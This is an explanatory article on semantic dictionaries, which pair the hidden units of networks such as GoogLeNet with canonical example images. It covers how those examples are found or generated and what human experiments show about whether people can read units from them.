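# Describing the hidden units of neural networks by canonical examples

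## What a semantic dictionary is

A semantic dictionary is a table that pairs each hidden unit of a neural network with an example of what makes that unit respond. The examples are pictures for a network that classifies photographs, and would be audio clips for one that processes sound. Semantic dictionaries belong to interpretability, the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. A network produces thousands of internal numbers for every input, with no labels to show what they represent. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) introduced semantic dictionaries, and co-authors Ian Johnson and Chris Olah coined the name. The work grew out of demonstrations that another co-author, Alexander Mordvintsev, had built in 2015.

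### Layers, units and activations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer after the input layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The input and output layers are easy to interpret. In an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the output layer holds a score for each class, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". The layers in between are called hidden layers. Most of the computation happens there, and no designer decided what their numbers should mean.

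The network in the 2018 article is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers of adjustable weights and returns scores for 1,000 classes. Later papers often call it InceptionV1. Interpretability researchers usually group its layers into blocks with names such as mixed3a, mixed4d and mixed5b, and loosely call each block a layer too.

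GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same set of pattern detectors at every position of the image, and each detector in a hidden layer produces a grid of results. Olah and colleagues picture these results as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third runs through the detectors, or channels. In mixed4d, the "cube" is actually a long box measuring 14 by 14 by 528, according to the dimensions that Szegedy and colleagues list, so one photograph produces 103,488 numbers in this layer. Each of the 196 positions corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but the patch of the photograph that influences it is larger and overlaps with its neighbours' patches.

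A *unit* is one coordinate of a hidden layer. In an ordinary layer, a unit is a single neuron. In a convolutional layer, it is a channel, applied at every position. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also count units this way in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Olah and colleagues sometimes use "neuron" for one channel at one position and sometimes for the whole channel.

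An *activation* is the number a unit takes on a given input and, in a convolutional network, at a given position. GoogLeNet passes its sums through the rectified linear function, which replaces every negative value with zero, so activations in mixed4d are never negative. They otherwise have no natural scale, which is why *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a later article on the same network, describes them as unitless.

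If one fixes a position and reads off all 528 channels there, the result is an activation vector:

a = (a₁, a₂, …, a₅₂₈)

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat such a vector as a point in an activation space, with one axis for each unit. That makes it possible to ask about more than the axes. A *direction* is any vector v in this space, and the strength of the response along it is the weighted sum

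v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₅₂₈a₅₂₈

A single unit is the special case where v has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, so the sum equals that unit's activation.

Directions matter because some units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This report also uses the term *attribution* for an estimate of how much one part of a network contributed to the value of another part on a given input, such as how much one unit in mixed4d raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

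### Index, label and canonical example

Researchers can refer to a unit by its index, by a label, or by showing an example. The announcement of OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public collection of pictures for the units of several vision networks, includes a hypothetical researcher who uses both indices and labels. The researcher proposes that unit 447 of mixed4c is a car detector, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (unit 373 of mixed4b) and a window detector (unit 237, also in mixed4b). Other people can look at the pictures in the collection and judge whether the labels fit.

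| Way of referring | What it is | For one unit of GoogLeNet | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | The unit's address: a layer and a number | mixed4c, 447 | It is exact but carries no meaning, and the same address in another trained copy of the network leads to a different unit |
| Label | A word, phrase or sentence for what the unit responds to | "car detector" | A person or a program has to write it, and it may be too broad, too narrow or wrong |
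| Canonical example | An input, real or generated, shown as representative of what the unit responds to | A picture that strongly activates the unit | The reader has to work out which property of the picture matters |

Bare addresses cause problems in practice. OpenAI mentions five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation, and gives the confusion among them as one reason for linking every unit to its own page.

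A semantic dictionary identifies each hidden unit by a canonical example instead of an index. The 2018 article describes pairing every activation with a picture of its unit and sorting the pairs by the size of the activation. This involves both a table and a readout. The table is the dictionary proper. It contains a picture E₁, E₂, …, E₅₂₈ for each unit of the layer and stays the same for every photograph. The readout, which is what a person looks at, lists the pairs (Eₖ, aₖ) for a particular photograph and position in order of decreasing aₖ.

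"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" generates its pictures by adjusting an image step by step until it strongly activates the unit. It uses this method rather than picking photographs from a dataset because a photograph also contains things that only tend to appear alongside whatever the unit responds to. Other methods would also work, according to the paper, and the definition doesn't depend on which one is used.

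In a Google blog post with the same title as the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) say that learning "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is of little help even to experts, whereas with pictures one learns from the same event that "the floppy ear detector fired". The second report is a label that the picture enables a reader to supply, and even the inventors of the method use words for units in ordinary prose.

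The phrase "semantic dictionary" now has a second, easily confused use. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for a set of directions that an auxiliary network learns from the activations of several vision models. The 2018 dictionary instead consists of the pictures that go with directions.

### How the published notebook builds one

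Olah and colleagues released notebooks with the article, which contain runnable code that reproduces its displays. The notebook on semantic dictionaries is short and shows that they are simple to build.

1. The code loads a photograph, in one case of a dog and a cat and in another of flowers, and runs it through GoogLeNet as far as mixed4d. This gives the box of 14 by 14 by 528 activations.
2. It chooses a position. The display opens at the position that contains the largest single activation in the box. After that the reader is in charge: an invisible grid of 14 by 14 squares lies over the photograph, and moving the pointer to another square changes the position.
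3. It takes the 528 activations at that position and sorts them from largest to smallest.
4. It keeps the first four and drops the other 524.
5. It replaces each of the four indices with a picture. The pictures for the whole layer sit on one large sheet, 22 to a row. For unit n, counting from zero, the code goes to the row given by n divided by 22, rounded down, and to the column given by the remainder.
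6. Under each picture it draws a grey bar whose height is proportional to the activation. An activation of 1,000 gives a bar as tall as the picture, which is 110 pixels.

The fifth step is the literal dictionary lookup. It takes very little computation because the sheets of pictures have already been made. Making them takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so the authors supply them ready-made for GoogLeNet. Anyone who wants a dictionary for a different network has to make the pictures first.

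Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the pointer rests on its ear. Every unit, number and picture in the next table is invented.

| Unit | Activation | Row and column on the sheet | Picture found there | Height of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 620 | 13, 15 | A hanging flap covered in fur | 68 pixels |
| 77 | 410 | 3, 11 | Short brown fur | 45 pixels |
| 450 | 265 | 20, 10 | A snout with a dark nose | 29 pixels |
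| 18 | 190 | 0, 18 | A curved edge, light on one side | 21 pixels |

The display shows a row of four pictures with bars of decreasing height, but leaves out the first column. A reader would naturally summarize the row by saying that the network has found something like a furry ear at this spot, with a bit of snout nearby.

That summary leaves out a lot. A fifth unit with an activation of 185 would be omitted even though it is nearly as active as the fourth. If the 524 omitted units average only 15 each, their activations add up to 7,860, more than five times the total of the four shown. The limit of four was chosen to fit the screen and doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

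Activations have no common scale, so sorting by size favors units that run high on almost every image. A unit that rarely exceeds 50 may be at its maximum and still not appear near the front of the list. A large activation may also have little effect on the output, because the weights it feeds into may be close to zero. The article therefore combines its dictionaries with attribution, which ranks units by their estimated contribution to the output.

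### What the article claims for it

Olah and colleagues make three claims for semantic dictionaries, and they are of rather different kinds.

The boldest claim made for semantic dictionaries is that canonical examples represent what a network has learned more naturally than words do. On this view, describing a unit in words loses information even when the idea is familiar. For example, GoogLeNet has several units that a person would label "floppy ear", but they appear to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. Other things are visually familiar but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions so foreign to people that words can't describe them at all.

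The field's vocabulary now allows for this last possibility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and states that it need not have a natural human description. This definition doesn't show that a picture could convey such a concept. A person who has no words for an abstraction may also fail to understand it from its canonical example, so experiments with readers are needed to test whether examples do better than verbal descriptions.

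According to the article, the method works in any basis, meaning any set of directions that can be combined in exactly one way to give each activation vector. The individual units are the most obvious basis. In another invented example, two units both have an activation of 300 whenever a furry ear appears. We can replace their two axes with a pair of diagonal ones. The direction halfway between the units then has an activation of 300/√2 + 300/√2, or about 424, and the direction at right angles to it has an activation of 300/√2 − 300/√2, which is zero. One entry can then replace two, with a picture for the diagonal direction instead of one for each unit. The article uses this freedom to build groups of units that suit a particular photograph.

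There is little to dispute mathematically, since one can optimise an image for any direction as easily as for a single unit. The claim leaves open which directions should have an entry, and the answer may differ from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues explain that the axes have a special status in layers where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, as the rectified linear function does in GoogLeNet. Single units are a reasonable place to start in such a layer. In the residual stream of a language model, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, no operation picks out the individual axes, so a dictionary for it needs another source of directions.

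The remaining claim concerns attribution. Researchers had mostly traced contributions from input pixels to output classes, because both have a clear meaning. The same methods can compute how much a unit in mixed4d contributed to the score for "Labrador retriever", or how much a unit in an earlier layer contributed to that unit. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this arithmetic does not require a dictionary, but say that without one it would have been unclear what the results meant. For example, learning that unit 301 added 2.1 to the score is not useful without knowing what unit 301 responds to.

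This claim is about reading the results, and it holds only if the dictionary's entries are accurate. If the picture for unit 301 misrepresents the unit, even a numerically perfect attribution will lead the reader to a false but probably persuasive explanation.

### The choice of GoogLeNet

All the demonstrations in the article use GoogLeNet because its units seem "unusually semantically meaningful", though the authors did not know why. They published code so that others could try different networks, and they warn in their notebook that more elaborate displays may work better where meaningful ideas correspond less closely to single units.

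The caveat matters because, as the authors also explain, a semantic dictionary depends on each unit responding to roughly the same thing from one image to the next, and on its picture showing what that thing is. Their earlier work on GoogLeNet found many units that appear to meet this condition, but also many with less clear meanings, including polysemantic units. A single fixed picture suits a polysemantic unit badly, because the same picture appears whether the unit is responding to a cat or to a car. The authors suggest showing several different pictures for such a unit, or moving to a different basis. The demonstrations therefore establish only that a dictionary can be very readable in a case the authors picked because it was favourable.

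Zimmermann and colleagues later compared GoogLeNet with eight other vision networks, most of them newer. For each of 767 units, they showed people example images and asked which of two other photographs would activate the unit more strongly. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. This fits the caveat only loosely, because most of the differences between the networks were not statistically significant when the examples were real photographs. GoogLeNet compared better with the others when the examples were generated pictures. In that test, a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deceptive inputs significantly outperformed every other network except GoogLeNet. But researchers had developed and tuned the methods for generating such pictures mostly on GoogLeNet, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. Some of the clarity that Olah and colleagues noticed in GoogLeNet's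 units may therefore come from how the pictures were generated.

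## Canonical examples: how they are chosen or generated

The entries of a semantic dictionary come from one of two procedures. A researcher can search a dataset for the inputs on which a unit is most active, called *exemplars*, or optimise an artificial input until the unit is highly active, which produces a *feature visualization*. Both procedures are older than the semantic dictionary. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the optimisation procedure in 2009, and papers on exemplars often cite work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus from 2014. Early optimised images tended to look like noise, and much of the research up to the 2017 paper *Feature Visualization* was about making them readable.

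### Searching a dataset

To find canonical examples, a program runs a large collection of inputs through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and keeps the inputs with the highest values. For a convolutional unit, the program must first reduce a grid of activations to one score, and the choice of score affects which images it keeps.

Ranking images by a unit's maximum activation favours small, distinct objects, while ranking by its mean activation favours textures that fill the frame. Suppose a unit in mixed4d has an activation of 100 at one of its 196 positions in one photograph and zero at the others, and an activation of 20 at every position in a second photograph. The first photograph has the higher maximum (100 against 20), but the second has the higher mean (20 against about 0.5). *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues,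 2026) combines the two measures for features of the vision model DINOv3, adding 0.3 times the maximum to 0.7 times the mean of the positive activations. The first photograph would then score about 30 and the second 20.

A whole photograph usually contains much more than the thing the unit responds to, so the program also has to crop. It can cut out the region around the highest activation, or it can cut up the images before running the network. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes the second approach, cutting the training images into patches, resizing them, ranking them by mean activation and keeping the top 50. It accepts only one patch from each photograph, since overlapping crops of the same dog could otherwise fill the list. Duplicates also have to be removed from text examples, because web pages repeat the same licences and menus many times.

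The search is slow. Zhou and colleagues needed about 71 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to scan the ImageNet photographs for one feature, compared with 48 seconds to optimise an image with one common method. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how slow searching is, because a single scan can record the best photographs for every unit in a layer, whereas each optimised image needs its own run.

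### What an entry looks like for text

In a language model, an exemplar is a short passage with some of its tokens marked. Tokens are the words or word fragments into which the model divides its input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published such passages for thousands of features in a small language model. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Their display centres each passage on one token and shades every token on which the feature is active.

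Here is an invented entry for a feature that responds to the word "the" in mathematical writing. Bold type marks the active tokens.

| Activation on the central token | Passage |
|---|---|
| 7.9 | Let G be **the** group of symmetries of a square |
| 6.2 | and so **the** sum converges for every x |
| 2.1 | we took **the** average of both thermometer readings |
| 0 | she left the keys in a kitchen drawer |

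The marked tokens would tell a reader little without the surrounding words. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts, so their marked tokens alone would look the same. The marks are also needed because a feature can be active on less of the text than a reader would guess. For example, the model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the main feature for Arabic script is typically active only on the second.

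Entries for text are nearly always exemplars, because a passage is much harder to optimise than an image. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but no token lies a small step from "cat" in the direction of "dog".

### The top few or the whole range

The simplest entry shows only the few inputs that activate the unit most. This can be badly misleading, as with feature 62551 of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists passages that activate it. In 2026, the top three were about Redbubble, an online marketplace for printed designs, including how to make money there. A reader who saw only these would naturally conclude that the feature stands for Redbubble.

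The fourth passage reads like the questions-and-answers page of a honey shop, which could still fit a broader idea such as selling things online. The seventh is a release note about a software bug, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit. It is hard to think of anything that covers all of these. The feature is probably an extreme case, since it was noticed because two automatic methods had given it very different labels. Still, a reader could not tell from the top three passages that it was an extreme case.

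Bricken and colleagues noted in 2023 that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the top examples, but show other meanings at lower activations. They therefore divided the range between zero and the unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. A random sample of active tokens would be less useful because it would usually contain few strong activations, which are much rarer than weak ones.

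If the entry for their Arabic feature showed only the top examples instead of a wider sample, the feature would look more specific to Arabic script than it is. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, but this share rises to 98% for activations above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share of Arabic script in the training tokens (0.13%), so the weak activations are not simply noise.

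A reasonable argument for still concentrating on the top examples is that strong activations matter more individually. In this one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues think this probably holds for larger models too, but they have only heuristic arguments for it. Weak activations could also add up to a large effect because there are so many of them. Weighting each example by its activation is a way to check this. For the Arabic feature, most of the weighted total still comes from Arabic text.

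Examples from the lower part of a unit's activation range can also add to the meaning suggested by the top examples without contradicting it. Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing activation levels for one DINOv3 feature. The low-activation images showed green surfaces and painted lines, like a tennis court, often with no ball. The high-activation images always showed a prominent tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the top images would call this a tennis ball feature and miss the court-like surfaces.

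Zhou and colleagues point out that if the examples are all the inputs that activate a unit above a fixed threshold, most will be only just above it, because higher activations are rarer. Moving the threshold slightly can then add or remove many examples.

### Optimising an image

Feature visualization relies on the fact that one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a unit's activation. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

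x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation and η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still presents the method in this form, which goes back to Erhan and colleagues.

The rule usually produces an image full of fine, repetitive patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't look like anything to a person. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Researchers don't fully understand where the patterns come from, but according to *Feature Visualization*, an important cause is the way convolutional networks shrink their grids from layer to layer, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives.

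The usual response is to add a penalty:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much this counts against a high activation. A common choice for R is *total variation*, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. One version adds up the squared differences. Take three rows of six pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1:

| Row | Pixels | Penalty |
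|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 |
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Smooth gradient | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.2 |

The total variation penalty reduces noise, but it also penalizes a sharp edge five times as much as a smooth gradient. If the unit responds to edges, the penalty will blur the edges that the picture should show. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values to make pictures for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

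Random transformations address the same problem without assuming anything about what natural images look like. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that it effectively maximises the average activation over many versions of the image. This removes the advantage of patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid, but preserves features such as ears, which are still recognisable after a shift of a few pixels. In each of its 2,560 steps, the recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

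The same recipe represents the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and scales the waves so that the optimisation doesn't favour fine detail. In theory this changes only the route the optimisation takes, since the best image stays the same. In practice the pictures look much better, and the article leaves open whether this is because the optimisation is faster or because it reaches a different result.

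### Getting more than one picture

Optimisation tends to give one extreme example, which may show only one side of what a unit responds to. To address this, the program optimises several images together and adds a *diversity term*, which rewards differences between them.

To measure difference, *Feature Visualization* uses a table G for each image, called a Gram matrix. For channels i and j of a layer, its entry is the product of their activations, summed over all positions:

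G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(position) · aⱼ(position)

The table records which channels are active together but not where, so it captures something like texture or style. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between two images' tables, summed over all pairs of images. This term is highest when the images combine channels in different ways.

Unit 143 of mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. A single optimised picture contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, so a better guess is that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The exemplars support this guess, including a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur.

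However, pushing the images to differ can introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes. The images can also differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the term doesn't cleanly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls.

### Later methods

The 2017 method works poorly on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found a likely reason. They used this method to make images for the output classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, and the images had far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks.

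Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). It prevents the excess by fixing every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and optimising only the phases. This leaves plenty of freedom, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO has no penalty weight to tune and needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

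Making the images more realistic can lower their class scores. In one test, MACO images reached an average score of about 5. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping, the score rose to about 8, and when they also removed the noise, it rose to almost 12. The images, however, became less like natural photographs. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture may sometimes need an unnatural mix of frequencies to show what a network responds to.

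MACO became the usual point of comparison for newer methods, and some researchers still use it. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to the combined activation of several neurons. But MACO may not achieve its stated goal very well for hidden units. Görgün and colleagues made MACO images for 90 hidden units of the image classifier ResNet-50 and compared them with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On average, a MACO image produced a higher activation than one of these photographs only about 26% of the time.

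For VITAL, the figure was about 56%, even though VITAL doesn't try to maximise activation at all. It instead tries to give the generated image the same activation statistics as a set of real images. For a hidden unit, these are the 50 patches from the search described above. The main step is easiest to see for one channel with four positions, again with invented numbers:

1. In the generated image, the channel's activations are 3, 9, 1 and 5.
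2. The program sorts the channel's activations in each reference image and averages them rank by rank. Suppose the result is 0, 1, 2 and 8.
3. It gives each position in the generated image the reference value of the same rank. The lowest activation, 1, gets the target 0, and the highest, 9, gets the target 8. In the original order, the targets are 1, 8, 0 and 2.
4. It computes the mean squared difference between activations and targets, which is (4 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.75, and changes the image to reduce it.

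The program does this for many channels in several layers. Because it compares sorted values, things can appear in different places in the image. But an image with ten copies of the same ear would have too many high values, so the method discourages the repetition common in MACO's images.

Matching every channel would also copy things that often appear alongside what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to beaks and most reference patches include grass, the image would include grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its attribution to the unit, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. Errors in the attribution can therefore carry over into the image.

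The quality of VITAL's pictures also depends on the reference images. In a test on output classes, a separate image-recognition model correctly identified 67% of the pictures, but only 47% after Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references. This is a concern for hidden units, which have no class labels that could be used to keep unrelated images out. A partial solution for polysemantic units is to sort the reference patches into groups and make one picture for each group. The researchers did this for a single ResNet-50 channel and got separate pictures of burritos and dog bodies.

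Zhou and colleagues object to the search for a single best image. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) amounts to finding the most probable image under a certain distribution, and the most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. They prefer to draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

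where p is the distribution of natural images and β controls how strongly the samples favour high activations. To approximate p, they use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step they nudge the image towards a higher activation.

The reader can't easily tell what in these images comes from the network under study and what comes from the diffusion model. *Feature Visualization* had already raised this objection to earlier methods that relied on a learned model of images. When Zhou and colleagues switched to a diffusion model trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

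### The case for each kind

The main argument for optimised images, as already noted for GoogLeNet's dictionary, is that they separate causes from correlations. If nearly every dog in the dataset is standing on grass, the exemplars for a floppy-ear unit will all show grass too. In an image that starts as noise, grass should appear only if it raises the activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet's units were also checked with pictures made without any learned model of images. The argument is much weaker for VITAL and diffusion models, which use information from real photographs by design.

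Optimisation is also more flexible. For example, it can generate a picture for two units at once to show how they interact, even if no photograph in the dataset activates both.

The argument for exemplars is that they are real inputs that activated the unit, whereas an optimised image may show a pattern that never occurs in the network's normal inputs. Exemplars also cover the whole range of activations and include mistakes like the furry-looking spoon, which optimisation would be unlikely to produce. Fel and colleagues cite research in which people found exemplars more useful than feature visualisations for understanding convolutional networks.

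Optimised pictures and exemplars work well together. For unit 143, the optimised pictures suggested a hypothesis and the exemplars provided a way to test it. A dictionary with room for only one picture per unit loses one of these advantages.

### Similar-looking examples with different meanings

A *class prototype*, which is easy to confuse with a canonical example, is an image that represents one of the network's outputs, such as "tiger cat". The same optimisation can produce both. Prototypes are convenient for testing because the output already has a name, so the reader knows what the picture should show. Fel and colleagues' realism scores and many of the tests of VITAL apply only to output classes, so good results on them don't guarantee good pictures for hidden units.

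An *influential training example* is one that changed what the network learned. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed a way to estimate this influence in 2017. An exemplar, by contrast, only has to activate the unit, and the network may never have seen it during training. A training image could also help create a floppy-ear detector without being among the images that activate it most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests combining the two ideas by asking which training images most caused such a detector to fire.

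Been Kim and colleagues, also in 2017, had users collect a *concept set*, a group of examples of something they cared about, such as stripes, and then found a matching direction in the network's activations. With canonical examples, the reader instead starts with a unit and has to work out its meaning from what activates it.

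## How well people can read a unit from its examples

A semantic dictionary is useful only if people can work out from its pictures what each unit responds to. Researchers have measured this since 2020, mostly by asking people to predict which new images will activate a unit, since someone who understands the unit should be able to tell.

### The two-image choice test

Most of these experiments adapt a test that Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran on hidden units of GoogLeNet. Earlier studies had asked people to predict only a network's final output. Each trial has four steps:

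1. The participant sees reference images for one unit. Nine that activate it very strongly are on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it very weakly are on the other.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One is among those that activate the unit most, and the other is among those that activate it least.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
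4. The screen reveals the right answer.

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If people know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Under this simple model, an accuracy of 80% means that they know the answer in 60% of trials.

Borowski and colleagues made the test easy because they wanted to estimate the best performance that people could reach. The two new photographs come from opposite ends of the unit's range, so a rough idea of the unit is often enough. If the strongly activating images all show dogs with floppy ears, and the new photographs show a spaniel and a bridge, a participant will pick the spaniel whether they think the unit responds to floppy ears, to fur or to dogs in general. Participants can therefore choose correctly without being able to say what the unit detects. The researchers were often surprised by correct choices and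 could not explain how participants had made them.

### Photographs and generated pictures

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the reference images were photographs, and in 82% when they were feature visualizations made with the 2017 recipe. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50%. They were also more confident with photographs than with visualizations, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage of photographs surprised the researchers, who had included them only as a baseline.

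Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage here, because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people use these methods to understand how a network handles ordinary images, so the pictures should help with that. Their reply seems right for a semantic dictionary, which is meant to explain the activations that a photograph produces, but it leaves open whether generated pictures are better at showing which part of a photograph matters.

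The original dictionary shows one generated picture per unit and no weakly activating images. In a second experiment, 23 people took several versions of the test, including one much like the dictionary's format. Their accuracy was about 65% with a single generated picture, compared with 73% with a single photograph. In the simple model above, 65% accuracy means knowing the answer in only 30% of trials. But a reader of the dictionary has some help that the participants lacked, such as the entries for other units active at the same spot.

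Showing more images improved accuracy, especially with photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy in the second experiment was 91% for photographs and 72% for generated pictures. Three participants said afterwards that the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions. This suggests that a dictionary would be much easier to read if each entry had several photographs, including some weakly activating ones, though it would take up far more of the screen.

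People who knew convolutional networks well did about as well as people who did not, with no significant difference between them. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen units with units picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from a list in *Feature Visualization*. The hand-picked units were only slightly easier, which is evidence against the suspicion that published pictures come from a few unusually clear units. However, with ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

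### Covering part of an image

The two-image choice test can't show whether generated pictures separate causes from correlations. A participant who wrongly believes that a unit for floppy ears responds to grass may still choose the right photograph if it shows a dog on a lawn.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) asked people to choose between two copies of the same photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. To choose correctly, a participant had to know which part of the photograph the unit was responding to. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed 50 for each type of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task to estimate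 the best achievable score.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Generated pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A rule that ignores the unit and always chooses the copy in which the main object is more visible was 63% accurate, which makes even this small benefit look less impressive.

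Accuracy varied widely between units. It was close to chance for many and high for a few, including one that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Because the squares had a fixed size and shape, they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. A more precise test might favour generated pictures.

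Fel and colleagues later used a similar task to compare MACO, a newer way of generating pictures, with the 2017 recipe on three networks. In a pilot, people who saw no reference images still chose correctly in 83% of trials, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers placed that square on another object or on a different part of the same object. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who had scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for the analysis.

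MACO's pictures raised the odds of a correct choice to between 2 and 2.5 times the odds without pictures, whereas pictures from the 2017 recipe brought no significant improvement. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. All the units in this study were output units for 19 classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so the study doesn't show that MACO makes hidden units readable.

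Görgün and colleagues included hidden units when they tested VITAL with 42 participants. For nine units of ResNet-50, people chose correctly in 95% of trials with VITAL's pictures, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those from the 2017 recipe. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL led MACO by eight answers. Görgün and colleagues give no score for people who saw no pictures, which can be high; it was 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot. The order of the three methods is plausible, but nine units are too few to say how much VITAL helps in general.

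### Larger networks and less extreme images

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-image choice test to find out whether larger networks are easier to read. One reason to expect this was that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Another was that a larger network has more units, so each unit may be less likely to serve several purposes.

More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed all quality checks. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as reference images, accuracy was around 80% for every network, even though the networks differed widely in how well they classified images. Photographs were again more helpful than generated pictures, even for the ResNet-50 trained to resist deceptive inputs, whose generated pictures were unusually informative.

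For two of the networks, people's accuracy fell sharply when the test used less extreme photographs, from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile, instead of those at the very ends of each unit's range. The reference images stayed the same. The drop was already sharp at the 99th percentile, even though a photograph at that level activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does. With generated pictures as references, accuracy fell close to chance for the less extreme photographs. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were often no easier than others in the harder versions.

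This test might be unfair if a unit responds strongly to one thing and more weakly to another. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest ones. That makes a sharp change in behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, because responses to different things can overlap in strength. A dictionary has a problem either way, because many of the activations it displays for a typical photograph will be moderate.

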